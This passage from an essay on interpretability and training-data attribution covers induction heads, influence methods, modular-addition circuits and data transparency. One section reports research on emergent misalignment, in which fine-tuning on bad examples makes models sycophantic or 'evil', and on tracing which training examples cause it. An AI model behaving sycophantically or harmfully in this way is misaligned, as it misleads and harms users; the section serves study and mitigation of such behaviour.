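With a batch of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch reduces the number of updates by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. Predicted and observed numbers of tokens correlated at 0.986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

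It may matter for smaller models. The formula gives about 390 updates for Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each. In the 14-million-parameter model that Chen and colleagues trained, the score began to rise steeply only after more than 1,000 updates.

The formula says nothing about whether the heads form at all. For that, Aoyama and colleagues varied two properties of the text. *Frequency* is the proportion of tokens that repeat an earlier token, as when "Aunt" occurs again after "Aunt Sally". *Reliability* is the probability that the same token then follows, in this case "Sally". They generated text from the statistics of real word pairs, trained 60 models with different combinations of the two properties, and fitted a boundary between success and failure:

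$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

The required reliability is about 0.20 if half of all tokens are repeats, 0.37 if a tenth are, and 0.89 if a hundredth are. Reliability matters more than the number of repeated pairs. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, 9% of tokens complete a repeated pair, and the heads form. Swapping the two values gives the same number of repeated pairs, but the heads do not form, because copying would be wrong nine times out of ten.

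This helps explain the XML files, where a repeated token usually has the same successor. It also explains why deleting a tenth of the samples only caused a delay, if the remaining text was still above the boundary. Nobody has tested this explanation by calculating frequency and reliability for the Pythia data before and after the deletion. In a further experiment with artificial languages, repetition alone was not enough. When each token in the underlying language was independent of the one before it, the prefix-matching score stayed low even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9.

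### How components respond to changes in the data

Chen and colleagues start with a known mechanism and search for the data behind it. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead take many kinds of data and measure how each component responds. This response, which they call a *susceptibility*, estimates how a component would change if the training data shifted slightly, for example towards legal text or computer code.

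They estimate this without retraining. Their program makes many small random changes to the trained weights, favouring those that keep the loss low. It records how the overall loss varies with changes to one component C, and how the loss on a particular token y after a text x varies. The susceptibility is

$$\chi^{C}_{(x,y)} = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\ \ell_{(x,y)} - L\big)$$

where $\phi_C$ is the increase in overall loss due to changes in C, $\ell_{(x,y)}$ is the loss on the token, and L is the overall loss. After they subtract the component's average, a negative value means that changes that damage the component also tend to make the token less likely. The component therefore probably helps to predict it. A positive value suggests that the component works against that token.

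They applied this to a language model with 3 million parameters, two layers and no MLP blocks. The pattern of responses separated its induction heads from heads that handle common short phrases, although the method used no labels for the heads. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extends the approach to Pythia-14M, with 780,000 tokens in context, and finds clusters for patterns such as the starts of sentences, mathematical notation and code-like syntax.

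These results link kinds of text to parts of a network, but they don't establish that the text caused those parts to form. A susceptibility describes how the finished model would respond to slightly different data, whereas the text that formed a head may have had its effect much earlier in training. Baker and colleagues checked that susceptibilities differ from losses and from the effects of ablation, which shows that susceptibilities carry new information but not that they predict the outcome of retraining.

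The time at which a text has its effect is the subject of Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. They measure the influence of one example on another rather than on a component, and argue that it should change most when a model switches from one way of solving a task to another. If the model has a probability π of using the new solution, the switch adds the following term to the covariance between the losses on examples i and j:

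$$\pi(1-\pi)\,(\mu_i^{\text{old}}-\mu_i^{\text{new}})(\mu_j^{\text{old}}-\mu_j^{\text{new}})$$

Here μ is the average loss on an example under each solution. If the new solution lowers the loss on one example by 1 and on the other by 2, the term is 0.5 when the two solutions are equally likely, 0.18 when one solution has a probability of 90%, and zero after the switch is complete.

Lee and colleagues tested this in a small network that learned the properties of animals and plants. While the network was first learning to distinguish animals from plants, the example "dog" helped it learn about "sparrow". Later, when it was learning to distinguish mammals from birds, the same example made it worse at "sparrow". Retraining without "dog" confirmed this reversal. When they removed an example for only part of the run, the effect was largest during the period when its measured influence was highest.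 They also report that in language models, influence changes suddenly for tokens such as brackets and repeated sequences at known stages of development.

A single score for a text's effect on an induction head therefore describes only one stage of training. Text that speeds up the head's formation could later have little effect on it, or even harm it.

### Using internal features to find training data

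Knowledge of a model's internals can also help answer an ordinary why-question. Suppose a chatbot has become sycophantic after fine-tuning, and its developer wants to find the training examples responsible. If she uses one sycophantic reply as the query, the top examples may match its wording or subject rather than its flattery. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a direction inside the network as the query.

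The direction v is a list of numbers, one for each activation in some layer. One way to get it is to average the activations over replies that show the trait, do the same for replies that do not, and subtract. A sparse feature can also supply it. The strength of the trait on an input x is the dot product of v with the activations,

$$f_v(x) = v \cdot a_\ell(x)$$

and Concept Influence puts this into the influence function in place of the loss on a reply. The result estimates how far extra weight on a training example would push the activations in that direction. It takes about as long to compute as an ordinary influence function because it still needs gradients and curvature.

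A cheaper method comes from work on *persona vectors*, which another group, also led by a researcher named Chen, published in 2025. Persona vectors are directions that appear to control traits such as "evil" or sycophancy. To score a fine-tuning example, the program compares the response in the training data, y, with the response y′ that the model would give before fine-tuning:

$$\text{score}(x, y) = v \cdot \big[a_\ell(x, y) - a_\ell(x, y')\big]$$

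This is the *projection difference*. A high score means the training response shows much more of the trait than the model's own response, so imitating it should strengthen the trait. Kowal and colleagues derive it from Concept Influence by ignoring the curvature and the way parameters connect the activations on different inputs. The last step of the derivation is a rough approximation.

A still simpler method, the *vector filter*, scores only the training response. Suppose two training responses each have a value of 4 in the "evil" direction, while the model's own responses to the two prompts have values of 1 and 3.8. The vector filter scores both examples 4, while the projection difference scores them 3 and 0.2. The second example's projection difference is low because the model already behaves much like that example and has little to learn from it.

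| Method | Query | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Loss on a response | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Strength of a direction, using gradients and curvature | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | Strength of a direction, compared with the model's own response | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | Strength of a direction in the training response | 57 seconds |

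Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on *emergent misalignment*. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four data sets, which contained bad medical advice, insecure code, faulty mathematics or objectionable opinions. Half the examples in each set were harmless. They ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom, and retrained the models. A language model then scored the retrained models' replies from 0 to 100 for how evil or sycophantic they were.

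Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait, and training on only those examples made it stronger. In the tests of "evil" in Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence did best on all four data sets. The two low-compute methods often did about as well as ordinary influence functions. Kowal and colleagues also report competitive results for these two methods on a real fine-tuning data set, where bad examples had not been deliberately made half of the data.

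Luo and colleagues found that deleting influential examples hardly changed how often a model abstained. The misalignment tests may have come out differently because half of each training set taught the bad behaviour, so a reasonable ranking could remove much of its cause at once. The test is therefore useful for filtering data, but it is an easy test of attribution. It shows that the top-ranked examples matter as a group, but doesn't show that their individual scores are accurate.

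Concept Influence also depends on v being the right direction. If v represents hostile vocabulary rather than a willingness to cause harm, the method will find examples that teach hostile vocabulary. The retraining tests guard against this to some extent, because the judge scored the replies without using v.

### One prediction, divided three ways

*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's output into shares that each belong to one parameter, one training example and one training step. The shares add up to the output. Adding the shares of all the parameters in a layer gives that layer's total, and adding a training example's shares across all parameters and steps gives that example's total.

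The method relies on the fact that training moves the parameters in steps. At each step, the change in an output equals the average gradient along the line from the old parameters to the new ones, multiplied by the distance moved. Suppose the output is θ² and one step moves θ from 1 to 2. The gradient is 2 at the start and 4 at the end, with an average of 3, so the output changes by exactly 3. If one example contributed 0.7 to the movement, another 0.4 and weight decay −0.1, their shares are 2.1, 1.2 and −0.3. (Weight decay is a rule that shrinks the parameters a little at every step.) Over the whole run, the decomposition is

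$$f_N(x) = f_0(x) - \sum_{s}\sum_{k}\sum_{i} g_{s,i}(x)\, u_{s,i}(x_k) - \text{decay}$$

where $f_0$ and $f_N$ are the outputs before and after training. For step s, $g_{s,i}(x)$ is the average gradient of the output with respect to parameter i, and $u_{s,i}(x_k)$ is the amount that training example k subtracted from that parameter. The last term collects the shares of weight decay. TracIn uses a similar product but takes the gradient at one point, so its scores need not add up to the output. Eichin and colleagues also account for AdamW's running averages, through which an example can affect later steps.

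In practice, the program has to approximate the average gradient by sampling points along each step. With 100 points, the sum reproduced every classification by the three small networks tested. With 10 points, it matched only 75% of the decisions of a transformer trained on modular addition.

That transformer memorised the training sums first and learned to solve new ones much later, a delay called *grokking*. Output-layer parameters had the largest shares during memorisation. The attention and MLP layers then gained importance, followed by the layer that reads in the numbers. After memorisation, a training sum most influenced other sums whose results differed from its own by regular intervals.

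To test their interpretation, Eichin and colleagues copied the attention layer and the first MLP layer from the finished model into a new network with random values everywhere else. The new network learned to solve unseen sums within 200 steps, without memorising first. This experiment, rather than the shares, provides strong evidence that those layers contained most of what the model needed.

At larger scales, the full table of shares would be far too big to store. Eichin and colleagues simulated one update at each of 37 checkpoints of EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, using a new batch each time with the same mix of languages as the original data. MLP layers accounted for most of the early progress, and attention layers became more important after about step 60,000. Because the researchers used new batches and added up the examples in each one, these results do not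 identify any document that the original model learned from.

Even an exact division does not show what would have happened without a particular example. In the earlier training run on the numbers 1, 2 and 6, the 1 would get a share of 0.5, the change during its own step, but skipping it would have lowered the final value by only 0.125. Eichin and colleagues say their method is not designed to give causal explanations. When they used its scores to predict the effects of removing training data from two image classifiers, the predictions were about as good as TracIn's and slightly worse than TRAK's, and none of the methods did well.

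## Whether one kind of explanation can replace the other

Chen and colleagues used both kinds of explanation in their search for the text behind induction heads, because they had to know what the heads do before they could ask which documents strengthened them. That does not show that researchers always need both. A complete account of a model's mechanisms might make its training data irrelevant, or a complete account of its training might make it unnecessary to look inside the network. Some have also argued that the two are versions of a single problem.

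### Predicting an output from the weights alone

The case for ignoring the training data has three premises:

1. A trained model's output probabilities depend only on its parameters and the prompt.
2. The training data affect those probabilities only by way of the parameters.
3. A complete mechanistic explanation covers everything about the parameters that matters to the output.

If all three are true, the training data D add nothing to the prediction of an output y for someone who has such an explanation:

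$$p(y \mid x, \theta, D) = p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

The first two premises are hard to dispute for an ordinary language model. If a chatbot looks something up on the web, the text it finds becomes part of the prompt. The third premise concerns an explanation that nobody has. While the mechanism is only partly known, knowing the training data can improve a prediction. Someone who knows that thousands of documents name the capital of Australia, and only two name the builder of some bridge, can guess that the model is more likely to be right about the capital.

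Predicting a model's output is also an odd test of an explanation, because anyone who has the parameters can run the model and read off the output without understanding anything. If the parameters make the training data unnecessary, they make the mechanistic explanation unnecessary too. A mechanistic explanation is useful mainly because it lets people predict what would happen if something were different.

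An explanation by mechanism can't replace an explanation by training data, because two models with the same mechanism can depend differently on their data. Suppose that one model is the mean of 1, 2 and 6, and another is the mean of 3, 3 and 3. Both have the single parameter θ = 3, so they have the same mechanism and give the same output. Leaving out the 6 lowers the first model's θ to 1.5, while leaving out a 3 doesn't change the second model's θ. Studying θ can't reveal this difference, because a leave-one-out effect compares two training runs and the finished parameters come from only one of them. Zhang and colleagues likewise distinguish component attribution, which works mainly at test time, from data attribution, which traces an output back to training.

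The weights may also change soon. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that most deployed language models go through further training or fine-tuning. Even a complete account of the current parameters would leave open how new training data will change them.

### One training set, two ways to add

A full account of the training data could tell us how a model works only if the data determined the mechanism. A single training set that produced two different mechanisms would show that it doesn't. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported such a case in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained small transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 58, with the total wrapping around to zero after 58. The networks all had the same task but appeared to learn different algorithms.

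A clock face with 12 hours makes the two main ones easier to follow. Both place the numbers around a circle, 30° apart.

- The *Clock* algorithm adds the angles, as GPT-J seems to do with its helices. For 10 and 3, that makes 300° + 90° = 390°, or 30° after a full turn, which is the position of the 1.
- The *Pizza* algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this point lies on a line through the centre at an angle of 15°. The midpoint of 6 and 7, which also add up to 1 on a clock, lies on the same line. Every sum has its own line, so the network only has to work out which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint.

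The Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre itself, which lies on every line. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some are close to it. The two algorithms therefore give different logits to a candidate answer c:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

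Here w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. On the clock face, the extra factor is 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, so a Pizza network should be less confident about the second sum even though both have the same answer.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. In a network whose attention gave every position the same weight, they isolated one circle at a time and compared the logits with the formulas. The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation and the Clock formula for about 75%. With one circle isolated, this network's accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between the two input numbers, whereas the accuracy of a network with ordinary attention did not depend on how far apart the numbers were.

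As attention strength increased, the networks changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to change. Some networks may have combined the two. Many others used neither, because their representations of numbers did not form circles. Only 34% of the one-layer networks were counted as circular, as were between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers.

A defender of data-based explanation could reply that whether a network learned Clock or Pizza depended mostly on its architecture, so someone who knew the data and the architecture could often have predicted which. Data, architecture, settings and random seed together determine the result, apart from differences in hardware arithmetic. But data attribution scores only the training examples, and both kinds of network were trained on the same sums.

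A more damaging reply is that the two algorithms are not really different. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded Zhong and colleagues' Clock and Pizza networks and examined all the neurons for one circle together. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc, as one would expect of a Pizza network, with two dimensions capturing more than 99% of the variation. The researchers found similar results in hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

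Several of the same people had already proposed a common description in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025). It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which is about finding a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each group of neurons in a network narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that best fits all the sets. McCracken and colleagues compare the networks to two programs that run the same search procedure, one with a linked list and the other with a queue.

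These replies weaken the best-known example, but some of the variety may be real. The equations for the disc assume circular representations, and most of Zhong and colleagues' networks lacked these by the criterion Zhong and colleagues used. That criterion required a score of at least 99.5%, so a slightly irregular circle would have failed it. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circular structure as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, citing Zhong and colleagues as part of the evidence. Nobody has yet established what all the non-circular networks do.

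### Circuits that recur across models

Language models provide evidence on the other side. Tigges and colleagues tracked circuits over 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads detect the name that occurs twice, and others use this information to steer attention away from that name. "Name-mover" heads then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the end of the sentence.

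The heads in these roles changed during training. One became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one after about 30 billion, but the model's performance stayed stable because other heads took over. The three steps remained the same at every checkpoint tested after the circuit had formed. Larger models used the same steps with small differences. For instance, the 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of head that the others used to detect repeated names.

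Random seeds also seem to have little effect on the timing. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined previous-token heads in nine training runs at each of four Pythia sizes. The heads typically emerged after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. Across the runs, the training step alone accounted for 95% of the variation in how strongly the best such head attended to the previous token. The heads' positions in the network varied more. Trott measured only where the heads attend, which does not show what the model uses them for.

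Trott distinguishes several ways in which two circuits can be the same. They may perform the same function, occupy similar positions, form at similar times, connect to other components in similar ways, or correspond to similar regions of the weights. The Pythia results support similarity in function and timing but much less in position. Whether the data determine the mechanism therefore has no single answer. For simple tasks, the data and the architecture may roughly determine which steps a model uses and when it learns them, but not which heads carry them out.

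Even this is uncertain, because the Pythia models share an architecture and a training setup as well as their data, and the similarities could come from any of these. Tigges and colleagues also expect more variety in harder tasks, which allow more solutions. A single trained model can also use different circuits for variants of one task, as Rai and colleagues found. When neither variant's circuit worked on the other variant, their strongest connections had a median overlap of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was only slightly higher, at 0.54, when both circuits worked on both variants, so counting shared connections is a poor way to tell whether two circuits do the same thing.

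Even if every network trained on a certain text developed exactly the same circuit, a researcher could infer the circuit from the text only because somebody had already looked inside one of the networks. The full list of sums in Zhong and colleagues' training set, for example, contains no reference to circles. Data attribution therefore cannot replace a mechanistic explanation, regardless of how the dispute about clocks and pizzas is resolved.

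### Structures left over from training

A mechanistic explanation may be wrong if it ignores how the mechanism developed. Naomi Saphra argued this in 2023 in *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient. She begins with the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. The history of the behaviour suggests that the cuckoo is exploiting the birds that feed its chicks, though Europeans once thought those birds were being hospitable to a guest.

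Her argument can be set out as follows:

1. Researchers usually work out what a structure is for by studying the finished network.
2. Training can leave structures that have lost their function, like the human tailbone, and others that arose as side effects and never had one.
3. In the finished network, such structures can look like ones the model uses.

So an explanation based only on the finished network may give a role to something that has none.

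One of Zhong and colleagues' networks may contain a leftover from earlier in training. It used the Pizza algorithm and had three main circles, each with a partner circle on which numbers nearly opposite on the main circle were close together. The partners could therefore correct the Pizza algorithm's errors, but the network's accuracy was 99.7% with the main circles alone, 16.7% with the partners alone, and 100% with all six. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the partners formed early to compensate for these errors, then lost most of their influence as weight decay shrank the parameters. They did not test this with checkpoints.

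Automated interpretability metrics measure how well a written description of a feature matches the inputs that activate it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) suggests that features from a network with random parameters can score as well as features from a trained one. If so, a good score cannot show that the model learned the feature, let alone that it uses it.

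However, a researcher can test whether a structure is a leftover from training without knowing its history, by disabling it and seeing whether the output changes. Zhong and colleagues found that the extra circles matter little by running the trained network with only some of its circles. They did not need their conjecture about training to do this.

Saphra anticipates this reply. An intervention may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, where it can behave erratically whether or not the structure being tested matters. Changing one unit can also miss its interactions with others. Both problems occur in practice, as the components that compensate for ablated ones showed. In such cases, earlier training checkpoints provide further evidence. But Saphra accepts that causal claims require interventions, and that some simple claims, such as that a neuron activates for a certain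 property, need no evidence from training history.

She put it more strongly in an interview with Quanta Magazine (2025), saying that without knowing a model's origins "you don't understand why anything works". This combines two questions. One is why a head matters to an output, which can be explained by what the head does now. This is a constitutive explanation, and it can be complete without the head's history. The other is why the model has such a head at all, which requires an etiological explanation of how the head formed.

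Saphra proposes studying a model's history by repeating an analysis at several checkpoints, rather than by listing training documents. She describes a project in which text classifiers trained with different seeds fell into separate clusters. One cluster might have contained slower runs that would later join the other. Checkpoints showed that some runs did cross over, while others became more firmly part of their own cluster. The researchers learned this without identifying any influential training example, just as Tigges and colleagues could follow a head that lost its role without knowing which text caused the change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this as using training dynamics as a tool, for instance to decide between rival explanations of the finished model. Saphra's argument therefore supports adding checkpoints to a mechanistic explanation more than it supports adding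 data attribution.

### A theory of how mechanisms form

A general theory of training could in principle connect data to mechanisms without anyone having to trace each case. Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that such a theory is emerging, and they propose to call it *learning mechanics*. They point out that the architecture, data, objective and update rule are all known, and that researchers can record every weight and gradient. Developing a theory is still difficult because these ingredients interact in complicated ways.

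Their evidence includes simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, and empirical laws about aggregate quantities such as the loss. One practical success is that, with the right scaling rule, developers can find a good learning rate for a small model and use it for a much wider one.

Simon and colleagues hope the theory will help mechanistic interpretability by explaining how mechanisms develop during training and by making precise the assumptions researchers rely on, such as the idea that features correspond to directions in activation space. They compare interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics. Aoyama and colleagues' formula for when induction heads form is a small example of a law that connects training conditions to a mechanism.

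Learning mechanics probably would not make either kind of explanation unnecessary. Simon and colleagues expect it to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. It also mainly concerns aggregate statistics, and a law about average behaviour would not identify the document from which a model learned who built a bridge. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) set out stages towards a similar goal: predicting results from early signs in training, intervening when training goes wrong, and designing training to produce the desired properties. They say that prediction is so far routine only for the loss, and that the challenge is to extend it to capabilities, biases and safety.

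### Three kinds of attribution with the same methods

Zhang and colleagues conclude that input attribution, data attribution and component attribution differ mainly in perspective, because all three score the factors behind an output and researchers compute the scores with the same few techniques.

| Technique | Parts of the prompt | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or change one factor at a time | Deletion | Leave-one-out | Patching |
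| Average over many combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Estimate the effect from gradients | Gradient times input | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels, TRAK | COAR |

The gradient methods show the resemblance most clearly. They all estimate the effect of a change in some quantity u on the output q by

$$\Delta q \approx \frac{\partial q}{\partial u}\,\Delta u$$

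The variable u is an embedding in input attribution, an activation in attribution patching, and the weight of a training example in data attribution. If the logit of "Canberra" rises by 0.5 for each unit of an activation, and a patch would lower that activation from 5 to 1, attribution patching estimates that the logit would change by −2. The derivative is harder to compute in data attribution because the weight of a training example affects the output through the model's parameters.

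Fields that use the same techniques also face the same weaknesses. Removing one factor at a time underestimates the importance of both redundant documents and redundant attention heads, so a solution in one field may work in another. Zhang and colleagues' classification also has gaps. For example, they list methods that learn which inputs or components to mask, but none that learn which training examples to leave out.

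However, the same mathematics can be used to answer different questions. A score for the word "Australia" compares two prompts given to one model. A score for an attention head compares two runs of that model on one prompt. A score for a document compares a model trained on it with one trained without it. Suppose that the logit of "Canberra" falls by 6 without the word, by 5 without the head, and by 5 if the model is trained without any documents about Australia. These effects do not add up to 16, and crediting the documents does not reduce the credit due to the head, because training on the documents may have shaped the head, and the head carries information from the word.

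Even within input attribution, a common framework can reveal differences between methods. Zhang and colleagues recount that Han and others expressed eight methods as ways of approximating a model near one input. The methods use different definitions of "near" and different measures of error, so they address slightly different questions. This helps explain why their scores can disagree.

Zhang and colleagues say that the three kinds of attribution give complementary insights. This is persuasive as advice about methods, and accepting it does not require treating a list of training documents and a list of attention heads as interchangeable.

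### What each answer lets people change

Someone who knows which training data caused a behaviour can remove, add or rewrite data and train again. Because pretraining is so expensive to repeat, developers are more likely to apply a finding about pretraining data to their next model. Changing the data may affect many behaviours at once, but it requires no knowledge of the network's parts, and the corrected data can be reused for later models.

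Someone who knows the mechanism can edit the weights or change activations while the model runs, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the "Texas" features. Changes to activations are easy to undo, but both kinds of change are specific to one set of parameters. If an attention head loses its role during further training, as a name mover head did in Tigges and colleagues' study, an intervention on that head may stop working.

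Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes the usual way of designing models as expensive guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the training setup and start again. It proposes to steer training while it is under way. The company has a commercial interest in this view, but its description fits much of what developers do. Better data attribution would let developers make more informed guesses. Mechanistic explanations can help too, for example when developers use a direction in the activations to filter a fine-tuning set.

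### Who can ask which question

Outsiders can study how a model works only if they have access to its weights, or at least its activations. To find out which pretraining documents affected an output, they need the pretraining text and usually the weights as well. Input attribution by deletion requires neither the weights nor the pretraining text, as long as the developer provides output probabilities.

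| Model | Weights | Pretraining text | What outsiders can study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | Released | Released | Mechanisms and causes in pretraining |
| Pythia (EleutherAI) | Released | Released | Mechanisms and causes in pretraining |
| Llama (Meta), Qwen (Alibaba) | Released | Not released | Mechanisms, and causes in fine-tuning they do themselves |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Not released | Not released | Behaviour and causes in the prompt |

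Access to both the training data and the model can help even when nobody computes an influence score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used five Pythia models because their tokenizer and training text are public, which made it possible to count how often each token occurs in that text. Pythia also has 154 checkpoints per model. Tigges and colleagues, Trott, and Chen and colleagues all relied on this family, so much of the evidence about how mechanisms form comes from models released in 2023 with at most 12 billion parameters. Researchers can check these findings in Olmo 3, a more recent model.

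The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. Developers fill in a European Commission template with the types and approximate amounts of data, the names of large public data sets, and a description of other sources. For text collected from the web, they list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken from each, though small companies can give a shorter list.

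Developers do not have to identify individual documents in the template or release weights with the summary. A publisher could learn from the summary that a developer had collected text from her website, but not whether a particular article was in the training set. Attribution methods that use gradients also cannot be run from the summary alone, because they need the text of the documents and the model's weights.
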